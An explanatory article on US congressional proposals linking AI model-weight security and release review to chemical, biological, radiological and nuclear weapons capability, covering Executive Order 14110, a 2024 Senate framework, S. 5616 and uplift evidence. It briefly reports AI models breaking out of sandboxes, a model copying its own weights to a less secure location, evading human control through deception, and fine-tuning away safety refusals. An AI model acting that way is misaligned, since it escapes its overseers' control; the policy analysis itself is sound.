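# Proposals in Congress to tie AI model security to weapons-of-mass-destruction capability

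## Why weapons capability became a reason to secure AI models

Since 2024, members of the United States Congress have proposed special obligations for developers of AI models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some proposals would require developers to protect these models from anyone trying to steal a copy. Others would subject the models to federal testing or oversight. The proposals mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and most also address cyberattacks.

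As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no binding requirement tying AI model security to weapons capability. In December 2025 it enacted one part of the effort, a House plan for the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, to write a security playbook for AI developers. The playbook is guidance only, and the law omits the original bill's weapons-capability test. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

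### Weights, safeguards and theft

The part of an AI model most worth stealing is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well and that then determine how it responds to users. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) similarly defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs. A developer may spend months and large sums on training. Copying the weights takes far less time and money and leaves the original intact, so the developer may not notice the theft. The thief still needs powerful hardware to run a frontier model, which somewhat limits who could use one, but doesn't need the skill or data that went into making it.

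Developers use safeguards to limit what a model will do for its users. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it refuses dangerous requests, and others are separate software around the model. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share an underlying model but differ in how strictly the company guards cybersecurity and biology tasks. In Fable, the widely available version, automatic filters called classifiers block most biology research requests, and a different model answers instead. Organisations that want to use Mythos for biology can apply through a life sciences verification programme.

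Anthropic runs the classifiers and the application process as part of its service, so a stolen copy of the weights would run without them. The copy would keep the refusals trained into the weights, but further training can remove those. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a commentary (CNAS 2023) that such changes often cost only a few hundred dollars. That figure is for 2023 models. Changing a much larger model may well cost more, though still a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

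A developer that runs its own model can also see what its customers do with it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do this because the work passed through its systems. If a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines, the developer receives no records of its use and has no account to close.

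A security duty differs from a safeguard. It requires a developer to protect the model, especially its weights, against theft or sabotage, for example by restricting which staff and machines can access the files. The research organisation RAND has proposed graded levels of protection. A law could require either security or safeguards alone, but neither replaces the other. Strong security does not stop a paying customer from getting help from a poorly guarded model. Anthropic also complains of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers to capture some of its ability. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because distillation requires no access to the original file.

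Theft is also not a concern for open models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Whether the government should restrict such publication is a separate dispute. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government keep the option of imposing them while it gathered better evidence.

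### The argument for requiring security

The case for making security a legal duty, and for starting with models that have weapons capability, runs through four claims:

1. The model gives real uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm compared with what the same person could do without it.
2. Safeguards hold only while the developer controls the model.
3. Capable states or groups will try to steal it.
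4. Developers, left to themselves, will spend too little on stopping them.

The claim about safeguards is the best supported, and it is the only one that is mostly a matter of engineering. The remaining empirical questions are how much retraining it takes to remove a current model's refusals and whether the model loses useful ability in the process.

Intelligence services are best placed to judge whether states or criminal groups will try to steal model weights. Much of the evidence outsiders can see is indirect, including how AI companies behave. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he mainly wanted to protect the weights better from theft and improve alignment, meaning how well the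 model's aims match people's. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder to steal. The delay is good evidence that a leading developer fears theft, but it doesn't show that anyone has attempted it, and Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the decision.

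The claim that developers spend less on security than the public interest warrants comes from economics. If a stolen model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer, while the developer alone pays for the protection and loses time to its rivals. Companies do have selfish reasons to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable trade secrets. Whether they still protect them too little is hard to measure without knowing how likely theft is.

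Anthropic's announcement supports both readings. The company took on security work that no statute required. Yet Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that pressure would make a less cautious firm carry on. According to Mathur, he also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this scale was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Many of those issues may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how many could have given an attacker access to the model weights. In the same essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would make companies assess security risks before they begin training. A firm that has already done this work has a commercial interest in seeing its competitors do it too, but that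 does not make his description of the race wrong.

Governments with weapons programmes are among those best able to steal model weights, but they already employ specialists, so a chatbot would help them less than it would help novices. Theft adds to the danger if the model is good enough to help specialists too, or if the weights reach less skilled people through a sale, a leak or another theft. Studies of novices are relevant to the risk from that spread, but judging the risk from the original thief requires evidence of how much models help expert teams.

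### The evidence on biological and chemical uplift

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which makes it hard to measure. A model may answer hard questions about virology and still add little for a person who has textbooks, a search engine and instructional videos, or for one who cannot keep cells alive in a dish. The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give one group the model along with those other resources, give a second group only the other resources, and compare the results.

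In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work, on a larger scale than any earlier study. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the then-current LLMs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which ran without safety classifiers. After safety training and a short course in using LLMs, participants had to work out without technical guidance how to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a common laboratory virus and quantify RNA. Together, these tasks model building a virus from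 its known genetic sequence.

The primary outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

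There were signs that the model helped participants get partway. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would be a modest hindrance, to 2.62.

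The main comparison had less statistical power than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers caution against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants were beginners using the models of mid-2025, and several generations have followed. However, they did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

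Developers have to judge a model's capability differently, because they must decide what safeguards it needs before anyone can run an eight-week trial. On 17 July 2025, while the trial by Hong and colleagues was still under way, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The company treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received that classification for biological risk. OpenAI conceded that it did not have "definitive evidence" of such an ability and said it chose the classification as a precaution. It then did the same, with the same admission, for gpt-5-thinking, a version of the GPT-5 model that reached the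 trial's participants on 7 August.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with chemical or biological weapons that already exist, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from the earlier Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. It judged that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human expertise. The line between the two thresholds has become harder to draw. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards, even though it stayed below CB-2. A capable thief would be in much the same position, with access to a model without its safeguards.

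The November card for Mythos 5.2 again placed the model below CB-2, though expert evidence of its capability had grown stronger. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which specialist teams used the model on demanding projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. These are estimates and opinions rather than a measured difference between two groups, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

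There are also reasons for caution in how the company reaches these judgments. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision pointed to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive human evaluations and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. A developer that writes and grades its own tests and can revise the threshold may still reach the right answer, but legislators can hardly base a statutory duty on its judgment without some outside check.

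The trial and the classifications are compatible. Hong and colleagues tested whether 2025 models helped beginners finish a long practical procedure. They found no clear difference in completion rates but could not rule out a moderate one. OpenAI's classification was a precaution against a risk it could not exclude, which is consistent with a true effect of 1.4 or even of zero. Anthropic's judgments on Mythos 5 and its successors concern models released at least nine months after the trial ended, and CB-2 depends on how much a model helps experts, who can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The trial weakens any claim that mid-2025 chatbots enabled novices to make viruses. It is much less informative about what a trained team could do with a stolen 2026 model, for which the available evidence is thinner and more worrying. Neither company's classification covers radiological or nuclear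 weapons, though the bills commonly list them alongside chemical and biological weapons.

### Executive Order 14110

The federal government had linked weapons capability to the protection of model weights before the first congressional proposal appeared. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's first example was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other two were powerful automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception.

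A model met this definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards because, as Scharre explained in his commentary, users could easily remove the safeguards with further training. The definition also makes sense for theft, since it classifies a model by what its weights can do and ignores protections that a thief would leave behind.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from companies developing such models or intending to. They had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the companies protected the training process. They also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the government issued guidance for those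 tests, companies had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

At first, however, reporting depended on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, rather than on capability. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. A company can count these calculations from its own records, whereas a weapons test needs a finished model and an agreed method, and in 2023 the government was only beginning to commission such methods. Lawmakers faced the same choice in later bills when setting the trigger, the condition that brings a model or its developer under the rules.

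The order discussed model weights in detail but set no minimum level of protection. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. The order came closest to regulation by instructing the Secretary of Homeland Security to study CBRN misuse of AI and recommend ways to oversee the training, release and use of risky models.

A note in the U.S. Code records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a single clause in Executive Order 14148. This removed the basis for the reporting requirement without a vote in Congress. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which again singles out the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing or mandatory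 clearance. Because a president can revoke such orders, a duty meant to outlast an administration needs a statute.

### How a bill passes or dies

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees that handle its subject. Most bills go no further. If the committee's leaders want to advance a bill, they schedule a markup, a meeting where members debate amendments and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Because few bills get floor time of their own, members often try to attach theirs to one that is almost certain to pass. For security matters, they usually use the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which often includes the yearly intelligence authorization as one of its divisions. However, House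 and Senate negotiators settle the final text, and they can narrow or drop a provision without a separate vote on it. Any bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress expires. Its sponsors may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through the whole process again, sometimes under a different committee chair.

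## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, less than six months after Biden signed his order, four senators proposed a permanent framework with stricter duties. Companies building the most powerful models would have to meet security standards and obtain a federal licence before release. The senators were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans; Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a Democrat; and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. They made the proposal in a letter with a two-page outline attached, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, rather than in a bill. The Office of Senator Reed (2024) published the two documents together.

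Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent their letter to the Senate's AI working group (Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young), which was preparing its own plan for AI legislation. They called the letter an attempt to start a dialogue and invited comments until 17 May. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), the working group released its roadmap on 15 May, so comments that arrived at the deadline came too late to shape it.

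### Why four risks

The framework deals only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In their letter, the senators listed warnings about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and wrote that solutions to these problems would be important too. They offered their plan as an addition to other proposals, arguing that any comprehensive law should also guard against catastrophe. The launch statement, the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, adds that they wanted to put national security first while keeping the American AI industry ahead of foreign adversaries.

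A hearing seven months earlier, on 19 September 2023, gives a fuller explanation. Romney was the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, which questioned three experts from research organisations (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Maggie Hassan, the Democratic chair, opened by saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but less to catastrophic ones, such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons.

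Jeff Alstott of RAND then explained why those risks needed a new law when others might not. He said some agency already had authority over most uses of AI, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars or the Department of Health and Human Services for medical AI. But no part of government had clear authority to stop someone from releasing an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. He added that Americans hold diverse values but largely agree on national security and public safety, so a new regulator's mission could start there.

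The senators cited Alstott's testimony on the gap in federal authority. They did not repeat his point about agreement, but it fits their proposal. The two Republicans and two members of the Democratic caucus might have struggled to agree on what counts as bias or disinformation.

The framework, unlike the executive order, does not mention radiological threats. Yet the senators' letter cites a test in which a language model gave instructions for a dirty bomb, a radiological weapon that uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The senators added radiological threats in the bill that followed.

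Romney's remarks at the hearing help explain why the framework has so little detail. After listening to the witnesses, he doubted that senators could understand the stages of AI development well enough to write rules for each of them. He said that if he were running a company, he would put someone in charge and tell that person to hire the expertise. The framework similarly sets out what a regulator would oversee and leaves the regulator to write most of the rules.

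### The scheme, stage by stage

The framework would cover models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Neither condition depends on whether the model can help make a weapon. The senators expected the framework to cover only models that did not yet exist, which made it narrower than the licensing plan that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. Blumenthal's office gives GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples of what that plan would cover.

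The senators took the threshold of 10^26 operations from the executive order. Alstott (2023) had proposed the same figure in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his written testimony for the hearing, almost six weeks before Biden signed the order. The senators left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The order's reporting rule would therefore have covered a model trained on genetic data with 10^24 operations, but the framework would not have, even if the developer intended the model for bioengineering.

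The first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI development. They would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and check who their customers are, particularly foreign ones. The reports would give the government a way to notice a large training run that a developer had failed to declare.

A developer would notify the oversight body before it started training a model. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards meant to stop anyone from stealing the model or leaking it prematurely. Requiring companies to protect model weights goes beyond the executive order, which only required them to describe their security. However, the outline doesn't contain a standard or settle who would write one, and it doesn't specify whether developers should be able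 to withstand a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Reporting on compliance is also tentative, since developers "could be required" to do it.

A developer would need a licence to release a model. To get one, it would submit the model for evaluation, which would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. The licence would determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. Once a model was licensed for open-source release, its weights would no longer need protection, which may be why the senators wrote of models leaking "prematurely".

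The evaluation would consider only safeguards, so the oversight body apparently could not refuse a licence to a developer with poor security unless it counted security as a safeguard. Otherwise, it would need another way to enforce the security standards, and the outline includes no penalties.

The cybersecurity duty also falls only on developers, although they often train and run their models on rented machines. Alstott had wanted security rules for both the people handling the code and those handling the hardware, and adequate cybersecurity at any large computing cluster that could train a powerful model. The senators kept his reporting and customer checks for hardware companies but dropped the security requirement. A regulator could still influence a cloud provider's security indirectly, by holding the developer responsible for protecting the weights wherever it keeps them.

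The framework starts the security duty early enough. A thief can steal a model during training or as soon as it ends, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A duty attached only to the licence would not cover that period.

### Where to put the regulator

The senators suggested four options for the oversight body without choosing among them: an interagency committee, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency. In each case, they wanted it to include AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, with some staff on loan from other parts of government.

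The senators would model the interagency committee on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments review foreign investments for national security risks. No single department knows enough about all four threats, and a committee could draw on each department's specialists without moving them. But it can be unclear which member of a committee is responsible. Romney had said at the hearing that he would begin by putting one person in charge, which a committee makes harder.

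Commerce already had two useful agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. The executive order had also made Commerce responsible for receiving developers' reports. But the department had limited capacity. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the subcommittee that the bureau had only 300 people and was heading for a budget cut after inflation. He said a single Chinese memory-chip maker had reportedly employed 800 people full time to get around the controls by finding alternatives to American technology. Commerce is also responsible for promoting American business, which could make it reluctant to hold up a leading company's product.

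The senators cited the Department of Energy's expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories and its long experience with classified information. Of the four options, it looks best suited to protecting model weights, because it already has to keep nuclear secrets from foreign governments. But none of the experience the senators cited involves deciding whether a private company may sell a chatbot.

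The case for a new agency is that frontier models don't fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction. Allen thought the idea worth considering, either as a separate agency or as a new organisation inside an existing one. The third witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had watched the Department of Homeland Security start up. He warned that a new organisation easily makes mistakes if Congress gives it a great deal of money at once, but also runs into problems if Congress gives it a little and then forgets about it. He recommended funding it in stages, with clear milestones.

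Homeland Security came up at the hearing, and U.S. Senate records show that Alstott considered it a logical choice. Romney worried that it already had too much to do, and the framework leaves it out.

Any of these bodies would struggle to find qualified people. Allen had worked at the Defense Department's AI centre, which was authorised to have 100 staff. The department filled posts with military personnel who might know nothing about AI, and it had no course to train them. Borrowing specialists would help with biology or nuclear physics, where the government already employs many. It would help much less with AI, where the government would have to compete with the salaries of the companies it was regulating. The four senators and Hassan chose the Commerce Department in the bill they introduced that December, according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance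 in AI Act"* (2024), from the Office of Senator King.

### Too weak or too heavy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent comments on the last day. MIRI (2024) called the framework an excellent first step and one of the first in Congress to directly address extreme risks. It also welcomed the senators' emphasis on international coordination. Its main complaint was that they had considered only misuse by people and ignored the possibility that a model could cause harm on its own, for instance by launching a cyberattack to gain resources or copying its own weights to a less secure location.

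The licence evaluation would consider only the four risks, so a model that was hard to control but had good safeguards against misuse would pass. The cyber category might cover some autonomous attacks, though the letter describes cyber risk in terms of "bad actors". The oversight body would have to study new risks, but it could only report them to Congress.

MIRI also wanted evaluations during development, because a model could be dangerous in training or in internal use. Alstott had asked for assessments before training, at regular intervals during training, and before deployment. The senators kept only the assessment before deployment, along with the notice before training.

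MIRI's criticism of the compute threshold is only partly fair. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a fixed threshold lets through steadily more capable models. If that rate had held for the 32 months from April 2024 to December 2026, compute needs would have halved four times. Developers could now match an April 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the compute, roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The senators had anticipated something like this and wrote that the government would regularly re-evaluate the threshold, but they did not say who would change it. MIRI wanted the regulator itself to have that power. MIRI wrote that capability thresholds would ideally replace the compute threshold, but nobody can know what a model will be able to do until after training.

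MIRI also wanted evaluators to ignore a model's refusals when deciding whether to allow the release of its weights, because further training can remove those refusals. The framework would allow this approach but not require it, since it never defines a sufficient safeguard. MIRI further argued that companies should not assess themselves, and asked for mandatory outside audits of both safety and security. The licence evaluation would probably meet the request on safety, because the developer would have to satisfy the oversight body before release. The criticism is right about security, for which the outline offers at most a possible report by the developer.

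Others doubted that the danger justified new rules. At the hearing, which preceded the framework, Murdick questioned whether chatbots did much to lower the information barrier to biological weapons, which he considered extremely low already. He thought other measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, were probably more urgent. Alstott disagreed and testified that existing AI could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks. But when Hassan asked about the risk, he said researchers were still working out how large it was, and RAND had not finished its experiment comparing teams with and without AI.

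The senators partly conceded Murdick's point, acknowledging that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, but they argued that the risk became clearer once a single tool gathered it for non-experts. The later trial of mid-2025 models with novices found no clear difference in how many completed the central laboratory tasks, which suggests that Murdick had reason to doubt the chatbots of 2023. His doubt is a weaker objection to a framework for future models, and an evaluator that found a model added nothing dangerous could grant the broadest licence. The developer would still have paid for safeguards, security and the evaluation itself, because compute, rather than proven capability, triggers the requirements. The framework also does not address DNA screening, which both Murdick and Alstott had recommended.

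Paul Scharre gave the main argument against waiting for proof. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quotes him as saying that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm, because policymaking is slow and it is difficult to predict what a new model can do. This is a good reason to set up testing and reporting early, but a weaker argument for licences, which can delay useful products because of a risk that nobody has yet measured.

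At the hearing, Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, objected to "bureaucratic flexibility" when discussing government data. His objection also applies to the framework, which would let a regulator define both sufficient safeguards and adequate security. The framework limits that power by confining the evaluation to four risks, and its compute threshold would spare small companies. But the outline gave large developers little idea of what they would need to do to get a licence, or how long the decision would take.

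The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, has since objected to regulating AI model by model, though it was not criticising the senators' plan specifically. It considers the individual model a poor target because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. This is a real problem for the licence, because an evaluator could approve a model that becomes more dangerous once someone connects it to other tools. A system built from several models, each below 10^26 operations, would also need no licence. The objection matters much less for the cybersecurity standards, because a thief who wants a model's abilities has to copy its weights, whatever software the developer has built around them.

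## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

On 19 December 2024, with 15 days left in the 118th Congress, Romney, Reed, Moran and King introduced a bill based on their outline. Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, joined them as a sponsor. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce with the power to stop a company from releasing a model. It would also require developers to protect their model weights.

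The sponsors' joint press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan), quotes Romney as hoping that the bill would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it went no further. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the introduction as the only action. Congress has not created a comparable regulator since, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, reports that it has enacted no law giving an agency broad powers to regulate AI.

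### Which models the bill would cover

A "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" has to meet three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. It is either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
3. It is accessible to users in the United States.

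As in the framework, none of these conditions depends on whether the model can help anyone make a weapon. The condition about purpose excludes very few models, since any large chatbot is general-purpose. The bill still doesn't cover specialised biology models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The condition about American users is new. It probably exists to settle jurisdiction, so that a foreign company would have to follow the rules only if it offers its model to Americans. But it also makes it unclear whether the bill covers a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, which matters a great deal for preventing theft.

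The bill takes capability into account only in recommendations for changing the definition. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any such recommendations, based on the extent to which AI models can pose CBRN or cyber risks. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them, because nothing in the bill as introduced lets them take effect directly. The drafters may at some stage have meant them to, since the definition begins "Except as provided in subparagraph (B)", which is the subparagraph on recommendations.

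If compute needs fell at the rate MIRI had estimated, then after two years, when the Secretary's first recommendations were due, a developer could match a model at the bill's fixed threshold with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. That developer would have no obligations under the bill.

The bill defines a developer broadly, to include anyone who trains or fine-tunes a covered model or takes steps to start a training run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a particular task, and it usually takes far less compute than the original training. A small company that fine-tuned a published model above the threshold would therefore seem to take on all of a developer's duties, including guarding weights that were mostly already public.

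### One model's path to release

A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it in the United States would have to follow the new office's standards for red-teaming and other techniques during training. These standards could address only CBRN and cyber risks, but they could cover decisions as early as the choice of training data.

Before release, the company would run an evaluation that the office had designed. The sponsors call this a "take-home test". MIRI had argued that companies should not assess themselves, and the bill partly meets that objection because the government would write the test and the marking scheme.

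The test must measure whether the model's outputs pose more CBRN or cyber risk than a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. This amounts to a test of uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who had only the internet provided this kind of baseline.

The bill's baseline includes what a person could do with textbooks, search engines and any AI model too small for the bill to cover, so it would rise as small models improved. It excludes all covered models, even those already on sale, so a company could not defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's covered model was just as dangerous. The bill does not specify whether the person is a beginner or a trained biologist, although a model might help one a lot and the other hardly at all. The Under Secretary of Commerce in charge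 of the office would have to decide which to use.

The office would also write standard rubrics for judging whether a model has sufficient safeguards. A chatbot that could give dangerous help might therefore pass if its safeguards kept users from getting it.

The company would send its results to the office with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The Under Secretary could then open a review, but would not have to. A review would have to finish within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepted the notice, so a slow acceptance could lengthen the wait. Reviewers would apply the rubrics to the company's results, consult other agencies and check whether the company had complied with the rest of the Act. They could demand additional materials, but the bill doesn't specify whether these include access to the model, which reviewers would need to run their own tests.

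If the review found CBRN or cyber risks to national security that the company had not sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The company would have to be notified within five days of the end of the review and given an explanation. It could then submit new material and request a rereview. The office would have to prioritise the rereview and finish it within 90 days. The company could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days to decide. A company that lost its rereview and then appealed could wait up to 280 days for government decisions (three periods of 90 days and two of five), in addition to the time it spent improving the model. The bill provides no appeal outside the department, although a company could probably still sue under general administrative law.

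The sponsors compare this procedure to a CFIUS review, and MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* repeats the comparison. The comparison fits the notice, the deadline and the consultation between departments. But the bill gives the decision to one official, which is closer to Romney's idea of putting a single person in charge. The Under Secretary can only prohibit a deployment or take no action, whereas the framework's licence could have allowed release to vetted customers and forbidden publication of the weights. A company might get a similar result by proposing a more limited release after a prohibition.

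The press release also promises a "presumption of approval", but the bill doesn't contain the phrase. Under its closest provision, deployment is lawful unless the Under Secretary finds an unacceptable risk and notifies the company in time. That puts some pressure on the office to act, but it doesn't settle which side prevails when the evidence is unclear, as a presumption normally would.

The company has to evaluate its model and notify the office, but no provision expressly makes it wait for an answer. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reports that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, and the sponsors presumably intended this. The Secretary could also require it, because the bill allows regulations on timelines. Without such a regulation, a developer could publish its weights the day after giving notice, and a later prohibition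 would not get them back.

### The duty to protect weights

Section 7 directs the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards that safeguard model weights and other sensitive information. CISA would coordinate with the NSA, NIST and the new office. Section 8(c) requires developers of covered models to implement the standards and report to the office on how they have done so. The office would be allowed, but not required, to set up ways to verify those reports.

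The bill assigns a named agency to write the standards and makes compliance reports compulsory, settling two points that the framework had left open. Like the framework, it doesn't indicate the level of attacker capability that developers should be able to withstand.

A developer's duty to protect a model's weights depends on how much compute was used to train the model, what kind of model it is and where people can use it, not on the results of the evaluation. Measured CBRN risk affects only deployment. If the evaluation showed that a covered chatbot added no CBRN risk above the baseline, the office would have no grounds to stop its release, but the developer would still have to protect the weights. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would need neither protection nor review, however much it helped someone make a weapon.

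Keeping security separate from the test results makes sense because a thief might steal the model before it is ready to test. A model with dangerous abilities could also pass the review because of safeguards that a thief could remove or avoid.

The bill doesn't require stronger protection for more dangerous models. Under section 7, CISA could write graded standards, as RAND has proposed, and reserve the highest grade for models that did badly on the evaluation. But it could also write a single standard, which would be either too weak for the most dangerous models or needlessly expensive for the rest.

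Section 7 also sets no deadline for CISA to issue the cybersecurity standards. The Under Secretary, by contrast, would have one year from enactment to issue the red-teaming standards, the evaluation, the customer checks and the regulations for reviews. Within the same year, the Under Secretary would have to establish procedures for reporting on the cybersecurity standards, which might not exist yet. Developers could not implement those standards, and the office could not enforce them, until CISA issued them.

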